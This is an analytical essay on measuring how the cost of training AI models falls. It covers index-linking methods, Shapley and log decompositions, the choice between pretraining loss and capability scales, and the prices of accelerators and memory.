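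GEKS is harder to use for accelerators. Diewert and Shimizu warn that it becomes unreliable when distant periods have few products in common, and a seven-year window might contain no chip that was for rent throughout. GEKS also needs quantities, and cloud providers generally don't publish how many hours of each chip they rent out. It is more realistic to combine a short window with a hedonic regression and use rough weights, such as estimated chip stocks.

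### Linking one capability target to the next

Capability targets go out of date as well. Hardly any developer now spends serious money on a model as weak as GPT-2. To remain relevant, an index has to switch to a harder target, and it can only do so in a year when the cost of both is known. Suppose these are the costs:

| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy target | $40,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | no longer priced |
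| Hard target | not yet reached | $4 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |

If the analyst links the targets in year 3, the index falls tenfold on the easy target and then eightfold on the hard one, or 80-fold in all. If the analyst links them in year 4, it falls 20-fold and then twofold, or only 40-fold in all. The large difference in cost between the two targets does not affect the index either way, because each link uses only the change in one target's cost.

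The link assumes that the costs of both targets always change by the same factor. In year 3 the hard target cost 1,000 times as much as the easy one, so the assumption implies that the hard target would have cost $40 million in year 0. If reaching it with year 0 methods would really have cost $400 million, its cost has fallen 800-fold by year 5. In the overlap between years 3 and 4, the easy target's cost halved while the hard target's fell fourfold, which gives reason to doubt the assumption. An analyst should therefore price both targets for at least two years before dropping the easy one, and publish the result for each possible link date.

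Evidence suggests that the assumption fails for some real methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Some older methods may be unable to reach a hard target at any budget, in which case the target has no base-year cost.

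Pricing the old target in both years resembles a Laspeyres index, which prices the old basket, and pricing the new target in both years resembles a Paasche index, which prices the new basket. A Fisher-style average of the two would need the cost of reaching the new target with the old chips and methods. Nobody has done this, so an analyst would have to extrapolate the cost from smaller runs.

Linking through test scores has a similar weakness. Zhu estimates a single capability number for each model and connects older and newer benchmarks through ten anchor benchmarks, each with scores for enough models from both eras. An audit flagged six of the anchors because models might have seen their questions during training. Leaving these out barely changed the ranking of the models, but a price index also depends on the distances between them. Under one treatment of measurement error, the omission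 reduced the estimated annual fall in AI service prices by 0.40 in logs. Under another, the reduction was 0.17 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Dividing the saving among its causes

In the first section's invented example, the cost of a training run fell by $1.02 million. Better algorithms cut the bill by 60%, which saves $0.83 million if they are counted first, when the bill is $1.39 million, but only $0.56 million if they are counted last, because cheaper hardware and higher utilisation have already reduced the bill to $0.93 million. The developer got all three improvements together, so neither order is the correct one.

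The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. Three causes have six possible orders. The algorithmic saving is $0.83 million in two of them, $0.56 million in another two, $0.74 million in one and $0.63 million in one, for an average of $0.69 million.

| Cause | Saving if first | Saving if last | Shapley average | Share of dollar saving | Share in logs |
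|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.35m | $0.12m | $0.23m | 23% | 22% |
| Engineering | $0.15m | $0.05m | $0.10m | 9% | 9% |
| Algorithmic | $0.83m | $0.56m | $0.69m | 68% | 69% |

The log shares are the same in every order, because each cause subtracts a fixed amount from the log of the cost. Here they almost match the Shapley shares, but the two diverge when costs fall a long way. Suppose one cause cuts costs 100-fold and another tenfold. Whichever is counted first is credited with nearly all the dollars saved, so the Shapley average gives them 55% and 45%, while the log shares are 67% and 33%. Log shares are the better choice for an index that covers many years of rapid decline.

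Shapley averaging is more useful when the quantity to be divided isn't a simple product. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used it to divide the improvement in image classifiers among better algorithms, more computation and more data. They attributed 71% of the reduction in error between the models AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 to algorithms and 29% to computation.

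Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, larger models and datasets account for 81% of the predicted improvement and better methods for 19%. For effective compute, they extrapolate that from 2014 to 2023 algorithms contributed a factor of about 22,000 and physical computation a factor of about a million, which gives algorithms a larger share, 42% in logs. The two splits cover somewhat different periods and divide different quantities, neither of which is a fall in cost. A forecaster therefore can't use a percentage from one of these calculations in another.

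### When the causes interact

Log shares depend on the order in which causes are counted unless each cause changes the cost by the same factor whatever the other causes do. Suppose a new chip can calculate with 8-bit numbers, and a new training method keeps a model stable at that low precision. A training run costs $100 with neither, $60 with the new chip alone and $30 with both. The method alone saves nothing, because the old chip has no 8-bit mode. In logs, the method's share of the fall is 58% if the chip is counted first and zero if the method is counted first. A Shapley average over the two orders gives the method 29%.

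The cost identity hides this problem because its log terms always sum to the total change in log cost. If the analyst measures K at 8 bits once the developer uses that format, the gain from 8-bit training appears as hardware. If K stays at 16 bits, the gain appears as higher utilisation. In both cases, none of it is attributed to the method. The identity correctly records how P/K, U and F changed, but it can't show what would have happened without one of the improvements.

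Algorithms also interact with each other. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small modern Transformer at a time, usually back to an older version, and measured how much more computation it then needed. They multiplied these separate gains by the gain from moving from the LSTM to an early-style Transformer, which predicted a total saving of 21.7-fold. The direct comparison gave the 7.9-fold saving mentioned earlier. In logs, the separate gains add up to about one and a half times the directly measured gain.

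Their explanation is that modern components depend on each other. An engine from a Model T Ford might perform worse in a modern car than it did in the original. Removing one part from a modern system measures that part's contribution as if it had been added last, when the other parts already suit it. Shapley averaging would correct for this, but it requires a result for every combination of old and new parts. Ten changes would require testing 1,024 training recipes, each tuned separately.

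When a method saves more in larger runs, its gain depends on spending as well as on the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a method in which only part of the model processes each token. These models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. Because the method is the same throughout, the growth relative to the LSTM comes entirely from larger runs. An analyst who multiplied that growth by the growth in computation and split the total by log shares would credit algorithms with a gain that would stop if budgets stopped growing.

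### What a residual contains

Economists faced the same difficulties when they tried to separate technical progress from investment. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed what became the standard method of growth accounting:

residual = growth of output − (capital's income share × growth of capital) − (labour's income share × growth of labour)

The residual is the growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) describes it as the growth rate of a Divisia index. It measures the shift in what an economy can produce from given inputs, provided that each input earns the value of what it adds at the margin and progress makes all inputs more productive in equal proportion. If progress favours one input, the index can depend on the path the economy took and may not return to its starting value, even with perfect, continuous data. More frequent measurement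 would therefore not cure this kind of drift.

The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" because it also contains measurement errors and anything the analyst left out. The engineering factor in Hans Gundlach's split of the GPT-2 saving is the same kind of residual.

Calculating the engineering gain as a residual combines the errors in all the other estimates. Suppose an analyst knows the total fall in cost to within a factor of 1.5, the hardware gain to within 1.5 and the algorithmic gain to within 2. The engineering residual is then uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 if the errors are independent, and by 4.5 if they all shift it in the same direction, so an apparent doubling of engineering efficiency could reflect no real gain.

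Better measurement can shrink a residual, but it can also introduce new errors. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches remeasured the inputs to the American economy and found that the residual almost disappeared. Edward Denison, whose own estimate was larger, later traced part of the difference to the years covered and part to Jorgenson and Griliches's adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines. Once he removed both differences, their residual was far from zero. Jorgenson and Griliches had inferred machine use from electricity use. AI developers are better placed, because they can calculate utilisation directly from training speed and hours billed.

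Some economists have used statistical methods to split the residual among its causes. Hulten describes a study by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri of American electrical machinery makers from 1960 to 1980, in which the residual grew by 1.99% a year. They attributed 42% of that growth, the largest share, to economies of scale and 35% to technical innovation, so treating the whole residual as better technology would have overstated the effect of innovation.

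## What should be held constant: pretraining loss, a benchmark score or a capability scale?

The F in the cost identity, the number of FLOPs a run requires, is defined only once an analyst specifies what the model must be able to do. The target could be a pretraining loss, a score on one benchmark, or a position on a scale that combines many benchmarks.

| | Pretraining loss | One benchmark | Capability scale |
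|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity over years | Long, if everyone uses the same test text | Short, because models soon approach the maximum score | Long, but new data can change old scores |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak, though fresh test text helps | Weak | Better, since a developer would have to game many benchmarks |
| Covers post-training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relation to usefulness | Indirect | Direct, for the tasks tested | Broad, but in arbitrary units |

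### What loss measures

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss on a test text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(i)

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. Perplexity is exp(L), so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

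Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. The units must match too. Suppose two models give a passage of 1,000 characters the same overall probability, for a total loss of 300. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses per token are 1.2 and 1.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.3 for both.

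*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. The published losses of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.313 for Anthropic's Claude 1 therefore don't show that Claude 1 is the better model. Even OpenAI's own figures may not be comparable across models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that they don't correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

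### OpenAI's case for loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from training a very good compressor, and that later methods mainly put the resulting intelligence to use.

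机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, lists more practical reasons for using loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI supported the proposal with data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a series of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Using the same test data throughout is valuable for a price index. Loss also tends to fall smoothly as computation increases, so an analyst with one run just above the target loss and another just below it can estimate what reaching the target would have cost.

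*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four weaknesses of pretraining loss named in Pachocki's post. Developers' figures are hard to compare, loss is not tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows its minimum. Loss must have a minimum above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make developers' figures comparable by using a shared test set.

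The link between loss and usefulness is harder to fix. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. But OpenAI observed this after the fact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

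### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded two weeks later by publishing his company's pretraining losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. The most important for a price index is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

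Four OpenAI models show how much this can matter. 机器之心 reports their losses, which come from OpenAI, and their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability scale explained below.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores well below o3. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o scores about 129 and o3 about 147, a similar gap of 18 points. Anthropic's models provide a cleaner comparison because one company measured both quantities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

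An index whose target was a loss of 0.904 would count GPT-4o and o3 as the same product. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast capability changes at a constant loss. It covers 19 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, released between January 2025 and July 2026. All have downloadable weights, so Ivanov could measure their base models' losses on the same text, written after every model's training data ended, and correct for differences in how the models split text into tokens. At a given loss, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so an index based on loss would miss roughly half of that progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

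The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers can manipulate loss with little downside. According to 机器之心, he says a company could change how training winds down or add a second training objective to make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so they wouldn't notice. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

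If regulators limit how low a model's loss may go, developers have a reason to make their losses look high. With a price index, they would have a reason to make them look low, since a company that wanted to advertise cheap training could train on text resembling the test. Testing on new, secret text would make this harder. The remaining drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning, which matters more for regulation than for measuring prices.

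### Why one benchmark is not enough

Benchmarks test finished models, so their scores reflect post-training. But the scores have a minimum and a maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. When the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer measures the differences between them.

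An analyst can still price an old target after a benchmark saturates, since the cost of reaching 93% on ImageNet means the same thing in 2021 as in 2017. But the index soon needs a link to a harder target, and scores close to the maximum are unreliable because benchmarks contain errors. Low scores can also mislead, because random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options.

Contamination biases an index that holds a benchmark score constant. People post benchmark questions and answers online, the pages end up in training data, and a later model can recall answers instead of working them out. More answers leak as a benchmark ages, so the cost of reaching a given score usually appears to fall faster than it does.

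A developer can also raise a benchmark score without leaked test questions, by training on similar problems. Suppose a general model that cost $1 million to train scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark. A year later, someone trains a small model on thousands of similar problems for $10,000 and gets the same score. The index falls 100-fold, even if a general model costs as much as before. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence of specialisation in real models. Anthropic's models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than expected from their overall ability, and several scored lower than expected on GeoBench, which involves images.

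### Joining benchmarks into a scale

A capability scale uses many benchmarks to estimate one number for each model. Ho and colleagues assume that

score(m, b) = σ(αᵇ(Cₘ − Dᵇ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Cₘ is the capability of model m and Dᵇ the difficulty of benchmark b. If the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope αᵇ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

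The capability estimates are 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.51 for o3 at its high reasoning setting. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% and 82%. On an easier one with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, both models would score above 99%. The easier benchmark barely separates these two models, but it can still separate weaker ones. Because benchmarks of different difficulty have some models in common, the calculation can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

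Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. They also used the scale to estimate algorithmic progress, which is discussed two sections below.

The benchmark scores do not determine the scale's unit or zero point. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built on this method, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the newer one, so the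 gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 0.74 on the original scale and about 18 on the newer one.

"The cost of matching GPT-5" describes the same target whether the capability scale puts GPT-5 at 2.65 or 150. The scale's unit affects a price index only when an analyst puts a price on each point, as in a hedonic regression. The spacing between models then matters too, and it depends partly on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing the order of the models. A later section covers Zhu's audit of this spacing.

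Epoch AI calls its scale linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. When Epoch launched the index, five more points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, based on the time the task takes people. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that o3 can complete tasks that take people about 15 times as long as those GPT-4o can complete. This makes the scale easier to interpret, but task length is still not a close measure of economic value.

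The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's index scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. At the frontier trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites, that range covers nearly five months of progress.

The best target for the main index is the level of a named model on a capability scale. The evidence on post-training shows that loss is too narrow a measure, and developers can too easily train for a single benchmark. The analyst should freeze the set of benchmarks and the estimation method, or recalculate the whole series whenever they change, because a new benchmark could move an old model above or below the target. Models must also get the same allowance of computation for answering questions, or a developer could reach the target by spending less on training and more on answering. Loss on a shared test text would still be a useful second series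 for pretraining alone.

### Capabilities nobody could buy

If the target is a frontier capability, such as GPT-5's level, there is no training cost for 2020, because nobody could train such a model then. Economists face the same gap whenever a new product appears. In 1940, John Hicks proposed filling it with a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product.

Suppose that in one year developers know how to reach a new level, but the most any of them would pay is $1 billion, and nobody does it. The cost must have been above $1 billion. If somebody reaches the level for $400 million the next year, the cost has fallen at least 2.5-fold. But the $1 billion figure is hard to defend, because nobody knew what the model would be worth. It would also rise if investors became more enthusiastic, even if the technology didn't change.

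It is safer to start each target's series in the year a developer first reaches the target, although this leaves out the progress that made it reachable. Even the first cost in the series may be too high, because a frontier model often passes the target by a wide margin and therefore costs more to train than the target required.

### Reaching a level first and catching up

After one developer reaches a level, competitors can learn from its model as well as from published research. They can distill it, which means training their own model to imitate its answers or the probabilities it gives to each possible token. They can also use it to write synthetic training data, such as worked solutions. A model can learn more per token from this material than from ordinary text, so a competitor needs fewer FLOPs. The competitor's F doesn't include the FLOPs used to produce the original model.

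DeepSeek-V3's post-training, for example, used reasoning data from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, but V3's reported cost leaves out the development of R1.

Suppose a leading developer spends $100 million to reach a new capability level. Two years later, better chips and methods would let a developer reach the same level for $40 million without using a stronger model. Another developer reaches it for $10 million by training on a stronger model's answers, including the price of those answers. The cost of reaching that level has fallen 2.5-fold for independent training and tenfold for training on a stronger model's answers.

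The tenfold figure suits a company estimating the cost of matching last year's model. It is unreliable at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to imitate. The leader can still generate data with its own earlier models, but it can't get examples of abilities that no model has. A forecaster who applied the tenfold fall to the next frontier model would therefore overestimate the savings.

The cost of training a model without help from stronger models is hard to observe. Ordinary web pages now include text written by strong models, and developers use such models to choose which pages to keep, so even a company that never deliberately distils may benefit from earlier models. The best available approach is to publish one series for developers that report using stronger models' outputs and another for those that report using none, and to treat the second as an upper bound on how fast independent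 training is getting cheaper.

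## How fast has the price of computation for training fallen?

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 45% more peak performance each year between 2023 and 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the hourly rent for an H100 rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Both results concern P/K, the hardware term in the cost identity, but Epoch AI uses the purchase price of chips for P, while SemiAnalysis uses the rental price.

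### Buying, renting and owning

An owner pays neither of these prices for an hour's use. The owner's price is the user cost:

u = (rV₀ + V₀ − V₁ + E + B) / H

Here V₀ is the machine's market value at the start of the year and V₁ its value at the end, so V₀ − V₁ is depreciation. The interest rate is r, E is the year's electricity bill, B covers the building, staff and repairs, and H is the number of hours the owner uses the machine. Take an accelerator that costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, and three invented years:

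| | Ordinary year | Shortage | Much better chip arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $12,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Interest at 8% | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Electricity | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Building, staff and repairs | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $18,100 | $10,100 | $26,100 |
| User cost per hour, at 7,900 hours | $2.29 | $1.28 | $3.30 |

The purchase price is the same in every column. In a shortage, renters bid up hourly rents, while the user cost falls because old machines keep their value. When a much better chip arrives, the old chip's rent falls and its user cost rises.

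If everyone could foresee V₁, competition would keep rents close to user costs, because companies would buy machines to rent out whenever rents exceeded user costs. Over many years the two should fall at similar rates, but in a single year they can move in opposite directions, because owners have to guess V₁ and new data centres take time to build. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts were recently criticising cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years. The rise in rents then made a long working life more plausible, which lowers the annual depreciation an owner should charge.

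Rents also depend on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares data-centre contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of capacity. Contracts for three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts over $20 million, and five-year contracts $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building that capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread evenly over five years. An index that switched from five-year to short contracts could record a fourfold rise even if no price had changed. The contract length has to stay fixed, and one year is a reasonable choice for a training run.

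### What the average dollar bought

Epoch AI's series uses purchase prices. It covers 24 chips and starts in 2023, because earlier sales data are sparse. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Average TPP per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year, so the price of a unit of performance fell by 31% a year.

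Growth around the trend was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, an increase of about 49% a year over nine years.

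The average is well below the best chip available, as the figures for the last quarter of 2025 show:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.6 |
| Others | 2.42 | 9.0 |
| All | 2.32 | 60.1 |

Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but prices Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside developer couldn't have bought Google's chip at the price that makes it look two and a half times as good as Nvidia's GB300. An index of the best chip would therefore mostly measure Google's costs. To use Google's chip, outside developers would also have to adapt their software, which is written for Nvidia chips.

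The average also moves when the mix of buyers changes. Epoch AI's figures imply that performance per dollar fell by about 6% between the first and second quarters of 2023, although no chip in the data became more expensive. The drop came from Nvidia's customers increasing their share of spending. A matched-model index, which tracks the price of each chip over time, would avoid this problem, but it would miss nearly all the progress because the prices of individual chips barely change in the data. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 7% a year, and assumes that every other chip's price stayed the same.

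National data suggest a slower fall. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computation grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw capacity grew by over 200%. If the actual rates were close to these minimums, the price per unit of capacity fell by about 20% a year. We would expect some difference from Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI counts only new purchases, while the capacity in use includes older chips.

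### Which FLOP?

Numerical precision is the hardest quality change to adjust for in accelerator prices, because chipmakers keep adding shorter number formats with higher peak speeds. The H100's peak speed doubles when it goes from 16 bits to 8. It doubles again with sparsity, a mode that skips half the numbers if the developer has set them to zero in a fixed pattern. Few developers do this when they train large models.

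Its predecessor, the A100, has no 8-bit floating-point mode. In late 2023 the H100 gave 1.26 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, by Epoch AI's measure. The size of the price fall depends entirely on the formats compared:

| H100 format | A100 format | Operations per dollar, H100 relative to A100 | Fall in price per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.26 | 21% |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 2.5 | 60% |
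| 8-bit with sparsity | 16-bit | 5.0 | 80% |

The 21% figure applies to a developer who trains in 16 bits on both chips. The 60% figure applies to one who moves to 8 bits and gets an equally good model, though it is then partly due to the methods that keep 8-bit training stable. The 80% figure applies to almost no developers.

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that a shorter format does not count as progress by itself. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it gets the same total processing performance (TPP) in either format. The adjustment works only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and the published figures imply that Epoch AI used the 4-bit peak. For a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, the 37-fold gain over the P100 is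 about 25-fold.

The choice of number format can even reverse the direction of the index. Epoch AI reports that the GB300 gives 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. But the two chips have the same 8-bit peak, so the price of an 8-bit operation was about 13% higher on the GB300. An index for training should therefore hold the format fixed at one developers train in, show 16-bit and 8-bit series side by side, and exclude 4-bit peaks until developers commonly train large models at that precision.

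### Memory, bandwidth and networking

Buyers of the GB300 weren't necessarily making a mistake, because it also has about half as much memory again as the GB200. Training has to keep the model's parameters and a good deal of working data in memory, and the chip can calculate only as fast as data arrives:

attainable rate = min(peak rate, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second. Suppose a training job performs 250 operations on each byte it reads. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second and a bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes a second can run this job at its peak. Its successor has twice the peak and a price 60% higher, but its bandwidth is only 6 trillion bytes a second, which limits it to 1,500 trillion operations a second on the same job. The price of a peak FLOP has fallen by 20%, while the price of a FLOP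 the developer can use has risen by 7%.

The links between chips matter in the same way once a job uses thousands of them. Epoch AI's prices cover the accelerator card or module but not the server and network, so they exclude these links.

A hedonic regression could put a value on each of these features. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already uses one for desktop processors, with cores, threads, clock frequencies, cache memory, power and integrated graphics as its characteristics. A version for accelerators might be

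ln P = α + β₁ ln K₁₆ + β₂ ln(K₈/K₁₆) + β₃ ln M + β₄ ln W + β₅ ln N + β₆ ln E + maker effects + δD + ε

K₁₆ and K₈ are the chip's peak computing speeds at 16 and 8 bits, without sparsity. M is memory capacity, W is memory bandwidth, N is the speed of the links to other chips, and E is power consumption. D marks the later period, as in the time-dummy method.

A hedonic price model needs a variable for each chip's maker because software also affects price. AMD's MI300X has higher peak 16-bit performance and more memory than the H100, but its median posted rent in November 2026 was $2.92 an hour, against $3.92 for the H100, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) describes similar company variables for desktop computers, which capture factors such as name recognition and customer loyalty.

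Nvidia's H20 shows why a hardware price index can't be based on peak performance alone. Nvidia designed the chip for China, giving it fast memory but reducing its peak performance to satisfy American export rules. In late 2024, buyers paid almost three times as much per unit of peak performance for the H20 as for the H100. They paid more partly for the memory and partly because they had few alternatives, and it would be hard to separate these two effects with a regression.

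The separate coefficients would be very imprecise, because there are only a couple of dozen chips and their features tend to improve together. The Intel episode is also a reason to prefer measured speed on a fixed training job over any of the specifications.

### Rents and memory prices in 2025 and 2026

H100 rental prices fell for most of 2025. Amazon cut its price by about 44% in June, according to IntuitionLabs, and the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis tracks reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October. That price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for running AI models, especially coding agents. It has a commercial interest because it sells rental data and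 helps arrange deals, but its index draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese report of figures from the data company Silicon Data, puts the rise in the price of immediate rental for the B200, another Blackwell chip, at 28% between May and November 2026. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. All three increases were larger than those for the H100 and A100, so developers could not avoid rising prices by moving to the latest hardware.

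By Sarı's figures, the median posted rent for a B200 in November was $7.99, about twice the H100's. The B200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a FLOP was only around 10% cheaper to rent on the B200. Epoch AI's purchase prices imply a 43% saving per FLOP for the closely related GB200. Much of the benefit of the new generation was evidently going to the companies that owned the chips. Reserved rents suggest a larger saving for renters, with medians of $5.02 for the newer B300 and $3.26 for the H100. That would make a 16-bit FLOP about a third cheaper on the B300, although the two medians come from different sets of providers.

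Median posted prices can mislead when the mix of chips changes. The median for Sarı's newest group of chips, which consists of the B200, B300, MI300X and RTX 5090, rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Only the MI300X was generally available to rent at the start, and its median is now $2.92, so most of the rise probably comes from more powerful chips entering the group.

Posted prices can also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026 an index of H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis explains that providers tend to keep their posted on-demand prices unchanged for long periods and let the share of machines in use vary instead.

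Memory prices rose far more. DRAM is the working memory in servers, and a faster version of it sits beside the processor in each accelerator. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This means the average price rose about 4.5-fold. Quarterly increases are slowing. The market researcher TrendForce estimates that prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and expects a 20% rise in the fourth, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

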